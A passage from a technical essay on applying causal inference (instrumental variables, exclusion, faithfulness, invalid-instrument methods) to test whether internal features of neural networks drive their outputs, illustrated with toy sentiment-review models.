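The problem may not show up in artificial test models. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works and can use it to check their methods. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that works well on compiled models may therefore do worse on trained ones.

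The high correlations at the top of the table might suggest that a researcher can rescue exclusion by choosing two very similar prompts. This works for the interaction but not for the direct effect. In the example with Y = 0.2A + 0.1Z + 0.2AZ, let the edit change Z, and with it A, from 0 to some smaller value t. Then

PIE = 0.2t, PDE = 0.1t, INT = 0.2t²

Wald ratio = 0.3 + 0.2t

The ratio is 0.5 at t = 1, 0.4 at t = 0.5, and 0.32 at t = 0.1. As t shrinks further, the ratio approaches 0.3 and never reaches the pure effect of 0.2. A milder edit has a smaller direct effect, but it also changes the feature proportionally less, so the direct effect divided by the change in the feature is always 0.1.

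In the verb task, the correlation of 0.996 means that a head has about the same effect in either prompt. Information about singular or plural can still reach the verb through other heads, so for any one head, all the others are part of the bypass.

The researcher needs an edit that moves the feature a long way and changes little else. For a readout along a direction of length 1, δ_M has the same size as ΔA. Dividing the bound by ΔA then leaves the size of δ_B times the maximum curvature, so the interaction's share of the error depends mainly on how much else the edit changes. The direct effect's share also falls if the feature moves further while the rest of the change stays the same. Two adjectives that differ in tone but otherwise match in meaning, length and frequency are better candidates than "sturdy" and "flimsy", which also describe different levels of durability.

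### Where exclusion can hold

Exclusion holds for some parts of a network, though usually not the parts researchers want to study. The simplest case is the complete state of a layer. In the three-step network that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses as an example, the output depends only on the last hidden layer, so any edit to the input must act through that layer. The same is true of a standard transformer if the state includes the residual stream at every token position.

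This is true of every such network, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence of what the model has learned. It also doesn't hold for a single feature, which captures only a small part of that state.

In some newer designs, even a layer's whole state does not capture every route from an input edit to the output. A Gemma 4 model with per-layer embeddings receives information about the edited word again in later layers. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a state recorded before the fifteenth layer does not include what the second Engram module adds later. A model with attention residuals can read the outputs of much earlier layers directly, so the researcher would have to include those outputs in the state.

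Concept bottleneck models, which Bahadori and Heckerman studied with bird photographs, come closer to satisfying exclusion. If the final part of the network receives only the predicted concepts, an edit to the image can affect the label only through them, so exclusion holds for all the concepts taken together. It holds for a single concept, such as the color of a bird's back, only if the edit leaves the other concepts unchanged. The researcher can easily check this because the list of concepts is short.

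Many models of this kind also have a side channel. *scCBGM* (2026) predicts how measurements of a cell would change if some property of the cell were different. Its final stage receives the concepts together with a set of "unknown factors", which help the model reproduce details that the concepts leave out. An input edit that changes the unknown factors can therefore affect the output without going through any concept.

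A researcher can also create exclusion by cutting connections. In the review, suppose the feature comes from layer 10 at the period after the adjective. The researcher would have to block three kinds of attention:

- Attention to the adjective from every later token except the period.
- Attention to the adjective from the period itself in the layers after layer 10.
- Attention to the period from later tokens in layers 1 to 10, where they could pick up the adjective's influence too early.

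In a standard transformer, the adjective can then affect the end of the review only through the period's state at layer 10. That state is still a whole vector, so it contains other information besides what the sentiment readout measures.

Mei and Ma used a simpler method to find out where a response came from. They added text before a prompt in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then blocked attention to that text. The response of the selected components fell to 5.5 percent of its original size when the added text was an irrelevant sentence and to 9.6 percent when it was a competing task. Attention therefore carried most of the influence in this model. But blocking connections changes the network, and the feature may play a larger role in the changed network because the other routes are gone.

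### Holding the feature fixed

An economist who doubts the exclusion assumption usually has to argue about it, because no one can change the instrument while keeping the cause exactly as it would have been. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* points out that networks do not have this limitation, because a researcher can run the same input under any combination of changes. This makes it possible to measure the bypass:

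1. Run the original prompt and record the feature and the output.
2. Run the edited prompt and record both again.
3. Run the edited prompt once more, but reset the feature to its value from step 1 and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Subtract the output in step 1 from the output in step 3.

For a readout along a direction u of length 1, the reset replaces h with h + (A_old − A_new)u, which changes the readout and leaves the components of h perpendicular to u unchanged. Step 4 gives the pure direct effect. If it is far from zero, the edit violates exclusion. Direct effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average, so the researcher should also check each pair of prompts.

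Resetting A keeps the rest of the review the same, whereas prompts that happen to share a value of A can differ in other ways. In the first section's friendly review with the negative word, A is 0 and Y is 1. If we switch to the positive word and reset A to 0, Y is still 1, so the check correctly finds no bypass.

Step 4 alone can still mislead in both directions, as four simple models show. In each, the edit changes Z from 0 to 1 and A changes with it.

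| Model | Change with the feature held at its old value (PDE) | Change with the feature held at its new value (PDE + INT) | Wald ratio | Pure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0.5A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y = 0.5Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y = AZ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = the larger of A and Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third model works like the drug and the proteins. Resetting the feature removes the whole effect, so step 4 shows no bypass, but the feature does nothing without the new word. The fourth model has a backup route through which the word still produces the full effect after the reset, although the Wald ratio happens to match the pure effect. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues describe could produce results like this in a real network if later layers make up for the reset.

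The remedy is a fourth run that uses the original prompt but sets the feature to its new value. Subtracting this run's output from the edited prompt's output gives PDE + INT, the numerator of the error in the Wald ratio. Subtracting the original prompt's output from this run's output gives the pure effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses "controlled direct effect" for the effect of an exposure when the intermediate variable is held at a chosen level. Exclusion requires this effect to be zero at every level, so a researcher might also test values between the feature's original and new values. In the model Y = 0.2A + 0.1Z + 0.2AZ, the controlled direct effect rises from 0.1 at A = 0 to 0.3 at A = 1.

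A large effect can remain even if the model uses sentiment. If the network stores the same information at two positions and the researcher resets only one copy, the other can still drive the output. The check tests only one readout at one position, so a researcher who suspects a second copy should reset both. Every version of the check also overwrites an activation, which may put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce.

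Kim and colleagues report a measurement that resembles this check but does not test exclusion. Their instrument is the change that an attack makes to an image classifier's activations. They passed it through the remaining layers without the image's other features, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.0 percent in all nine combinations of network and dataset. They took this as evidence that the instrument has no effect of its own. But a signal that does nothing alone can still have a large effect in combination with others, as the drug does. The zero accuracy may even be evidence that the instrument does have an effect of its own. One of the datasets consists of pictures of the ten digits, where an uninformative signal should still lead to some correct answers by chance, so the change could be pushing the classifier toward wrong answers.

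Researchers who can change only the input can run a weaker test. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compares word changes that alter the logical relation between the sentences with changes that leave both the relation and the correct answer unchanged. If a change of the second kind moves the output, the words must be affecting it by some route other than the relation. For the reviews, a researcher could swap "sturdy" for "durable" and keep the cases where the sentiment readout stays the same. A change in the output would then show that this swap affects the output by a route that bypasses the sentiment feature. It would not show how much of the effect of swapping "sturdy" for "flimsy" bypasses the feature, because the two swaps change different things in the rest of the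 network.

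## What determinism does to conditional independence tests

The one-edit test of Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues assumes faithfulness, meaning every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph. In a neural network, an independence can also arise because one quantity exactly determines another. Unlike a brain signal or a protein level, each activation is a fixed function of the input, so it has no noise of its own.

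### Why no causal graph fits

If the edit Z exactly determines the feature A in the chain Z → A → Y, then A is constant once Z is known and cannot help predict Y. A and Y are therefore independent given Z, even though the graph has an arrow from A to Y. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a similar chain in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* to show that deterministic relations violate faithfulness.

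Choosing a different graph does not always help. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, give an example with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy copy of the mean. The counterpart in a network is an activation vector h, a readout A = u·h, and an output Y = A + D, where D is the effect of later text. Two independences hold:

- h is independent of Y given A, because h affects Y only through A.
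- A is independent of Y given h, because h determines A.

If an arrow joins two variables in a causal graph, conditioning on other variables cannot d-separate them. Under faithfulness, the first independence therefore rules out an arrow between h and Y, and the second rules out an arrow between A and Y, which leaves Y with no arrows. The Markov condition requires every independence in the graph to hold in the data, so Y would have to be independent of both h and A. But Y contains A, so no graph of these three variables satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov condition.

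Methods that rely on faithfulness can make serious errors here. The PC algorithm, a standard way to search for causal graphs, removes the link between two variables if holding some set of other variables fixed makes them independent. In a chain of three variables where the first determines the second, it disconnects the third from both, as *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains. Li, Dai and colleagues saw this happen in 3,000 US census records that listed age, sex, occupation, income, and the same income multiplied by a constant. The algorithm linked the two income variables only to each other.

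These failures occur only when the measured variables determine one another. If the rest of the review, C, varies and the researcher does not record it, A can vary while Z stays the same. C then acts as noise, and the test's reliability depends on how much C changes A.

### A readout that copies the edit

Suppose a readout reveals exactly which word is in the review, but no later layer uses it. The edit reaches the output through the bypass:

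A = Z

Y = 0.5Z + D

The edit Z predicts both the feature A and the output Y. When A is fixed, Z cannot vary, so Z is trivially independent of Y given A. The readout therefore meets all three conditions, and the test wrongly classifies A as a cause of Y. The regression of Y on A has a slope of 0.5 and leaves D as the residual, which is unrelated to both Z and A, so more data would not reveal the mistake.

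The proof fails at the step where Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues infer from the independence of Z and Y given A that A lies on every chain of arrows from Z to Y. They note that this inference is the only part of faithfulness their theorem needs. When A copies Z, Z and Y are independent given A even though the arrow from Z to Y does not pass through A.

An imperfect copy can cause almost the same problem. Let the edit move an unused feature m times as strongly as the rest of the review does:

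A = mZ + C

Y = 0.5Z + D

Here C and D are normally distributed with variance 1. The residual test should reject independence, because A has no effect on Y. The last column of the table gives the number of reviews that a linear version of the test needs to do so 19 times out of 20, at the threshold of 0.25:

| m | Share of words one can guess from A | Correlation of Z and Y after linear adjustment for A | Reviews needed |
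|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.33 | 70 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 320 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.05 | 3,200 |

The more accurately the word can be read from A, the harder it is to catch the false positive. The chance of catching it also depends on fitting a straight line. When m is 10, A clusters around 10 and −10, and a step function that jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 between the clusters removes almost all of Z's influence from the residuals. The theorem allows any function of A, so a researcher who fits a flexible curve to capture nonlinear effects makes this false positive more likely.

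### Accurate probes

A probe trained to tell "sturdy" from "flimsy" is meant to be this kind of readout. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* showed in controlled tests that probes can recover a property with high accuracy even when the model's task does not require it. In that case, the probe's direction may have no effect on the output.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor has to track the probability of each state, so they fitted probes to those probabilities. An ordinary least-squares probe had a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but changing the activations along its directions barely affected the model's output. A probe with a penalty on large weights had a higher error, 0.004, yet changes along its directions moved the output almost exactly as intended.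 The data included every sequence of up to eight tokens, so overfitting to a small sample cannot explain the difference.

Emneby and colleagues explain it by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose a direction has a covariance of 0.001 with the target and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, its weight is 10. With λ/n = 0.01, its weight is about 0.1. An unpenalized probe can therefore rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which later layers ignore.

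They found the same pattern when they probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. Replacing one person's value along the unpenalized direction with another's left the prediction error unchanged, while doing the same along the penalized direction roughly halved it. The unpenalized probe's accuracy is less impressive here, because they fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and measured accuracy on the same prompts.

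*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a readout that identified the truth with 100 percent accuracy. Small pushes along the readout's direction had no consistent effect on the model's answers in two experimental conditions. But in one condition, the model never answered truthfully without the pushes, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers.

### Hidden states that identify the prompt

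Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give a standard language model different final hidden states at the last token. The model therefore almost never discards the exact wording of a prompt.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one, and they prove that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.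 The theorem requires smooth activation functions of a kind that most language models use, and it doesn't cover weights deliberately chosen to give two prompts the same hidden state.

They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model or layer they tested. In GPT-2 small, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from one layer's states at every token position.

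The theorem is about whole vectors, but a similar argument applies to a single readout. Two different vectors have the same projection on u only if u is perpendicular to their difference. For any finite set of prompts with different hidden states, almost every direction therefore gives each prompt its own value. With exact arithmetic, fixing A would fix all the text up to that point, including the edit, even if the context varies, so Z would be independent of Y given A for almost every direction, whether or not the model uses that direction.

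Practical tests avoid this extreme by fitting a smooth curve, which in effect compares prompts with similar values of A rather than identical ones. The test can therefore be informative if both words occur at similar values of A. Rounding also loses some information. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no identical states in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found some with 4-bit activations.

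### Fixed or varying context

A researcher can vary only the text after the feature and keep the text before it fixed, apart from the edited word. Then only the edit can affect both A and Y. But A now has only one value for each word, so every readout that the edit changes will pass the test if the edit also changes the output. Even a random direction would pass, so passing isn't evidence that the feature drives the output.

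Letting the earlier text vary solves this problem but makes A a collider of Z and C. If C also affects the output by another route, the test is inconclusive even for a feature with a real effect, as in the toy model.

For the test to detect a real effect, some part of the context has to move A and reach Y only through A. Let W be a second word in the review, also chosen by a coin toss, and keep the rest of the earlier text fixed. Suppose A = Z + W, and compare a feature that the model uses with one that it does not:

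Used: Y = 0.5A + D

Unused: Y = 0.5Z + D

| First word (Z) | Second word (W) | Feature (A) | Y − D if used | Y − D if unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

The two middle rows have the same A but different edits. If the model uses the feature, the output is the same in both rows apart from D, and the test correctly passes. If the model does not use it, the output differs by 1, and the test correctly fails. Without W, both models reduce to A = Z and Y = 0.5Z + D, so no data on these variables could distinguish them.

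The researcher does not know whether W has another route to the output. If the true model is Y = 0.5A + 0.5W + D, the middle rows differ and the test is inconclusive, even though the model uses the feature. If later layers read a second copy of Z + W, the test passes even if nothing uses A. The one-edit test was meant to avoid assuming exclusion for Z, but in a network it can give a correct positive result only if W meets much the same condition.

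### Near-violations in finite samples

Some dependences may be too weak to detect even when no variable determines another exactly. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in simulated systems. It used λ-strong faithfulness, a stricter form of faithfulness that requires every dependence implied by the graph to appear as a correlation larger than λ, whichever other variables one holds fixed. In sparse random graphs with six variables, about half of the systems met this condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20 percent met it at λ = 0.1.

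They then tried to recover five-variable graphs by training neural networks to score every possible graph. The systems they could recover from 20 samples had a λ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 samples all had a λ below 0.05. Even with 8,000 samples, the method recovered only 35 of 90 graphs and got almost a quarter of the links wrong on average.

The one-edit test poses an easier problem, because the edit is random and the architecture rules out most graphs. But its conclusion depends on an apparent independence, so a weak dependence can still produce a false positive. For a readout with m = 10, the correlation that must be detected to avoid the false positive is only 0.05.

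### Causal discovery with deterministic relations

Several methods are meant to find causal graphs even when some relations are deterministic. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier ones, including one that removes every variable that is determined by other variables. In a neural network, this could remove the feature being tested. According to the review, the earlier methods also do not allow for hidden common causes.

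Li, Dai and colleagues propose a method with three steps:

1. Find the smallest groups of variables in which some determine another.
2. Search for a graph, ignoring any independence that arises only because the variables held fixed determine one of the two being compared.
3. Search exhaustively among these groups and their neighbors for the graph with the fewest arrows that fits the data.

This could work in the example with two words if the researcher records both. When the model uses the feature, a single arrow from A to Y explains the data. Without A, explaining the data takes two arrows, one from Z and one from W. When the model does not use the feature, a single arrow from Z is enough. But if later layers read a second copy of the feature, the method would still choose the arrow from A.

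The method's guarantee does not cover a feature that simply copies the edit. It requires the output to have fewer direct causes in a deterministic group than the group's size minus one. The group {Z, A} has two members, so the guarantee would apply only if neither directly caused the output. Counting arrows would not help either, because Z → A → Y and the graph in which Z affects A and Y separately both have two. The guarantee also assumes no hidden common causes, so the researcher would have to record all the context that affects both A and Y.

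Another option is to treat a whole vector as one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can hold between vectors even when it fails among their components. But in a standard transformer, the effect of an input edit always passes through a layer's complete state, so testing that state would reveal nothing about a particular feature.

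### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues designed factored space models to represent deterministic relations without a causal graph. A model starts with independent sources of randomness, called factors, and every other variable is a function of them. In the two-word example, the factors are Z, W and D. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, so the history of A = Z + W is {Z, W}.

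Fixing a variable can make factors depend on each other. If A = 0, then Z and W must have opposite signs, so knowing one reveals the other. To account for this, a variable's conditional history is defined as the smallest set of factors that determines the variable under the condition and whose possible values do not depend on those of the remaining factors. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if their conditional histories share no factor at any value of the third.

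The examples above give these histories:

| Case | Value held fixed | History of Z | History of Y | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, feature used | A = 0 | {Z, W} | {D} | No |
| Two words, feature unused | A = 0 | {Z, W} | {Z, W, D} | Yes |
| Feature copies the edit | Any value of A | Empty | {D} | No |

The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. This excludes coincidental independence. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the first result is independent of whether the two match. If the second coin instead lands heads 51 percent of the time, that independence disappears, so it was not structural. A stronger version of the theorem requires independence only throughout some small range of distributions.

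The framework also shows when a test is uninformative. If Z has an empty history once A is fixed, Z is independent of every possible output, so finding that independence is not evidence about the feature.

But a variable's history contains the sources of randomness it depends on, not the activations the network uses to compute it. When A = Z, the formulas Y = 0.5A + D and Y = 0.5Z + D define the same function of the factors, so a used copy and an unused copy have identical histories. In this framework, one variable is structurally earlier than another if its history is contained in the other's. By this definition, an output that depends on every word in a prompt would come after every feature of that prompt, including features that no later layer uses.

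Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results for variables with finitely many values and mention neural network interpretability only as an application that interests them. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extends the theorem to continuous variables and uses it to find a causal direction in a small example. In the example, if V1 is independent of V1 + V2, and this is not a coincidence, then V1 is a direct or indirect cause of V2. The independence holds if V2 = N − V1, where N is independent noise, because the sum is then N. However, the proof assumes that each variable in the causal model has its own noise, which a network's activations lack. Mayer leaves practical methods for causal discovery to future work.

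## Using several input edits at once

A single word swap gives one Wald ratio, which doesn't show how much of the effect came through the bypass. With several swaps, a researcher can compare their ratios. Let m be an edit's effect on the feature and g its effect on the output through the bypass. In the linear model,

effect of the edit on Y = b·m + g

Wald ratio = b + g/m

The researcher can measure m and the edit's total effect on Y, but b and g are unknown. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* that p instruments give p equations with p + 1 unknowns. Adding edits alone therefore never solves the problem. Each method for handling invalid instruments (those that violate exclusion or exogeneity) must replace exclusion with another assumption.

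### Do the edits agree?

If two edits both satisfy exclusion, both ratios equal b. Silva and Shimizu (2015), in *Learning Instrumental Variables with Non-Gaussianity Assumptions*, write this condition without dividing:

Cov(Z1, Y) × Cov(Z2, A) = Cov(Z2, Y) × Cov(Z1, A)

They show that two valid instruments always satisfy this equation, but that two invalid ones can too. Economists use the J test to check agreement among any number of instruments. All such tests assume that invalid edits would disagree, either with the valid ones or with each other.

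Disagreement between the edits' ratios is also hard to interpret. If the output responds less and less as the feature rises, a large edit and a small one can give different ratios even when both affect the output only through the feature.

Other methods work even when some of the ratios disagree. The majority rule assumes that more than half of the instruments are valid, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Given enough data, the median of the ratios then equals b. No other value can be the ratio for more than half the edits, because any two majorities share at least one edit, and each edit has only one ratio.

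The plurality rule assumes only that the valid instruments form the largest group with the same ratio. *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (2016) describes a voting method in which instruments that give similar estimates count as votes for each other. In one of its examples, none of the five instruments receives a majority, and the method treats the two with the most votes as valid.

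*Causal Inference for Nonlinear Outcome Models with Possibly Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2020) shows that the votes can also reveal when the majority rule is false. If half or fewer of the instruments have majority support, the rule is false, but it can also be false when more than half have that support.

Small violations are harder to detect because an edit with a weak bypass has nearly the same ratio as a valid one. *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments* (2021) therefore uses a stricter plurality rule for finite samples that groups together invalid instruments with similar ratios.

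Li and colleagues describe another approach, Egger regression, which allows every instrument to be invalid but assumes that the instruments' bypass effects are uncorrelated with their effects on the cause. The researcher plots each edit's effect on the output against its effect on the feature, fits a straight line with an intercept, and uses the slope as the estimate of b.

### Five wordings of one change

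Suppose a researcher measures one copy of a review's sentiment, but later layers read only a second copy. The researcher tries five swaps, such as "flimsy" to "sturdy" and "fragile" to "robust". The swaps raise the measured feature by 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0, and raise the output by 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio of output change to feature change is 0.5 for every swap, even though the measured feature has no effect on the output.

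Now suppose that the feature does have an effect of 0.5, and that the researcher chooses more varied edits:

| Edit | Change in feature | Bypass effect | Change in output | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flimsy" to "sturdy" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| "one star" to "five stars" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| "it broke" to "it lasted" | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "I returned it" to "I kept it" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
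| "sadly" to "happily" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The methods give these results for the two sets of edits:

| Method | Assumption in place of exclusion | Five similar edits (true effect 0) | Five varied edits (true effect 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement test | Invalid edits would disagree | Passes, with a ratio of 0.5 | Fails |
| Median | More than half of the edits are valid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Voting | Valid edits form the largest group that agrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
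| Egger regression | Bypass effects are unrelated to effects on the feature | 0.5 | 1.18 |

All four methods fail on the similar edits because these share a bypass whose effect is proportional to the change in the feature. Egger regression also fails on the varied edits, because the two that change the feature most are the ones with a bypass. This pattern is likely in a network, since a more emotive word tends to change all the features more.

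The result of the vote also depends on how many edits of each kind the researcher includes. Adding three more synonyms of "sturdy", each with a ratio of 0.8, would give that ratio four votes against three for the correct one and raise the median to 0.8. Unlike geneticists, who cannot invent new gene variants, a researcher can write as many synonyms as they like, so counting votes means little unless the edits differ in kind.

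Agreement is therefore evidence only if the edits have different side effects. To check this, a researcher can measure the average change each edit causes in the layer, at every token position after the edited words. They can then remove the part of each change along the feature's direction and compare the remainders using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Edits with a similarity near 1 should count as a single piece of evidence. The best set of edits would change the feature in the same way but have side effects in nearly perpendicular directions. Varying the position of the edit and the kind of word also helps.

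Varied edits can expose a bypass that depends on particular words, such as a direct association between "flimsy" and "bad", but not a second copy of the feature, because every edit that changes the first copy changes the second in proportion.

*Learning control variables and instruments for causal analysis in observational data* (Apfel, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test instruments without relying on agreement. The method resembles the one-edit test but also holds all the other measured variables fixed. Passing supports both a variable's validity as an instrument and the absence of hidden confounding. In data from Oregon's health insurance lottery, the method correctly identified the lottery as an instrument. But it requires every combination of treatment and instrument to be possible at given values of the other variables. In a network, this requirement fails if the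 researcher records the whole prompt, because the edit then determines the feature.

### PLACID

Zou and colleagues developed a method, PLACID, that needs only a set minimum number of valid instruments. For a single feature and output, their model is

A = f(edits) + noise

Y = bA + g(edits) + noise

The functions f and g can have any shape, and the two noise terms can be related, so hidden common causes such as the context are allowed. The effect of A on Y has to be linear. PLACID makes four assumptions:

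- The secondary variables are independent of each other.
- A form of faithfulness holds, so a secondary variable that acts on a direct cause of another variable is associated with that variable too, unless a further variable lies between them.
- Each primary variable has at least γ valid instruments, which directly affect it and no other primary variable.
- At least one of the new instruments that the method constructs is correlated with the cause.

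The third assumption replaces exclusion. The researcher must choose γ ≥ 1 but does not need to know which instruments are valid.

PLACID then works in four steps:

1. Test every secondary variable for association with every primary variable, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relations.
2. Find a primary variable that affects none of the others, which one can recognize because some secondary variable is associated with it alone. Remove it and its instruments, and repeat until the variables are in causal order.
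3. Construct new instruments from the original ones, and use them to estimate the effects.
4. Test which effects differ from zero, with a correction for the number of tests.

With two on-off edits and γ = 1, the method subtracts each edit's average and multiplies the results to form a new instrument. If at least one edit is valid, the bypass depends only on the other edit. The new instrument is uncorrelated with any function of that edit, so the bypass drops out.

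For example, let Z1 be +1 for "sturdy" and −1 for "flimsy", and let Z2 be +1 for "very" and −1 for "slightly". "Very sturdy" might add 1.5 to the sentiment readout, "slightly sturdy" 0.5, "slightly flimsy" −0.5 and "very flimsy" −1.5. With a bypass for the adjective, the model is

A = Z1 + 0.5·Z1·Z2 + C

Y = 0.5A + 0.3·Z1 + C

The adjective alone gives a Wald ratio of 0.8, while the adverb alone gives no ratio because its average effect on the feature is zero. The product Z1·Z2 has a covariance of 0.5 with A and 0.25 with Y, so its ratio is the correct value, 0.5.

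However, if the model reads a second copy of the sentiment, that copy also responds to "very sturdy" as a phrase. The bypass then depends on the product too, and both edits are invalid. Adding 0.2·Z1·Z2 to the output raises the new instrument's ratio to 0.9, further from the truth than the adjective's original ratio.

In a network, tossing a separate coin for each edit satisfies the independence assumption, a random logit bias can serve as the output's own instrument, and the causal order is already known. The requirement for a minimum number of valid edits is difficult to meet, because almost any edit has some effect on the output that doesn't go through the feature.

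γ also affects how strong the new instruments are. With five on-off edits and γ = 3, PLACID uses all products of three or more edits, which makes 16 instruments. With γ = 1, it can use only the product of all five. That instrument is strong only if the five edits together change the feature in a way that no smaller combination explains, and this effect would usually be tiny.

In simulations with 1,000 samples, hidden common causes and 10 or 20 primary variables, on average no more than 3 percent of the arrows PLACID reported were wrong, and it found at least 91 percent of the true arrows. A rival method that assumes the instruments have linear effects did much worse, with up to 83 percent of its arrows wrong. But every primary variable in these simulations had two valid instruments of its own, which favors PLACID. Zou and colleagues also applied PLACID to 21 genes and 42 genetic variants,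 for which the true graph is unknown.

Kang and colleagues estimated the effect of body mass index on blood pressure in 292,757 people, using ten genetic variants and an earlier method that also multiplies instruments together. Their result depended on how many variants they assumed were valid. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.174 to 0.646 when they assumed at least eight, but widened to −0.574 to 0.686, which includes zero, when they assumed at least six.

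### More features than edits

Including several of the features that an edit changes, instead of just one, makes exclusion more plausible, because the edit can then affect the output through any of them without violating it. But each additional feature adds an unknown effect. A set of k edits can identify the separate effects of at most k features, and only if the edits change those features in sufficiently different combinations.

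Take two edits and three features, with no other routes to the output:

| Edit | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 | Change in feature 3 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If b1, b2 and b3 are the features' effects, then

b1 + b3 = 1

b2 + b3 = 1

The data fit equally well whether features 1 and 2 each have an effect of 1 and feature 3 has none, or feature 3 has an effect of 1 and the others have none. Any weighted average of these two solutions fits just as well, and running more prompts would not determine which is correct. The data do show that features 1 and 2 have equal effects.

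A third edit that changes features 1 and 2 by 1 each and leaves feature 3 alone would settle the question. The output would change by 2 under the first solution and by 0 under the second. But an edit that changes the features by 1, 1 and 2 would add no information, because it is the sum of the first two edits and would change the output by 2 under both solutions.

This limit is severe in a language model. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions at each token position, so even 200 independent edits would leave possible effects undetermined along at least 3,896 dimensions at a single position.

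Invalid edits make the problem worse. Mei, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments*, explain that with two causes, each instrument is consistent with a line of possible effect pairs instead of a single value. They show a case where three of five instruments are valid, but a false pair of effects also fits three instruments because the lines for the two invalid instruments cross the line for a valid one at the same point.

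They prove that, even in the best case, a guarantee based only on counting valid instruments needs their number to exceed

(number of relevant instruments + number of causes − 1) / 2

With 20 edits, at least 11 must be valid if there is one feature, and at least 15 if there are ten. Mei and colleagues also show that a false winner is extremely unlikely if the instruments' effects are random and unrelated and there are more valid instruments than causes. This result does not cover synonyms with the same bypass, because their effects are related.

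### Learning a smaller set of directions

One response is to summarize the layer with fewer numbers before using instruments, often with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this can violate exclusion, because PCA may discard directions that the instruments change.

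Suppose a layer has only two directions, topic and sentiment. Topic varies much more between reviews, so PCA keeps topic and discards sentiment. A word swap raises sentiment by 1 and topic by 0.1, and each unit of sentiment raises the output by 0.5. The Wald ratio for topic is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, although topic has no effect on the output.

Lin and colleagues use the instruments to choose the directions. In the linear version of their method, the researcher:

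1. Regresses all the activations on the edits, which gives the average change in each activation per edit.
2. Uses a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the independent directions in which the edits move the layer.
3. Projects the activations onto these directions.
4. Uses the edits as instruments for the effects of the projections.

In their tests on synthetic data, changing the treatment along the directions found this way reliably improved the outcome, but using PCA first made the outcome worse.

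The method still requires the edits to affect the output only through the original high-dimensional treatment, and a layer's complete state in a standard transformer meets this requirement. But the researcher learns only about the directions in which the edits move the layer, which may not include the feature they wanted to study. In the example with topic and sentiment, the method finds the direction with 1 part sentiment and 0.1 parts topic, and correctly estimates an effect of about 0.5 along it. The researcher cannot tell whether this effect comes from sentiment at 0.5 per unit or from topic at 5 per unit, because both would produce the same data.

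### Weak edits

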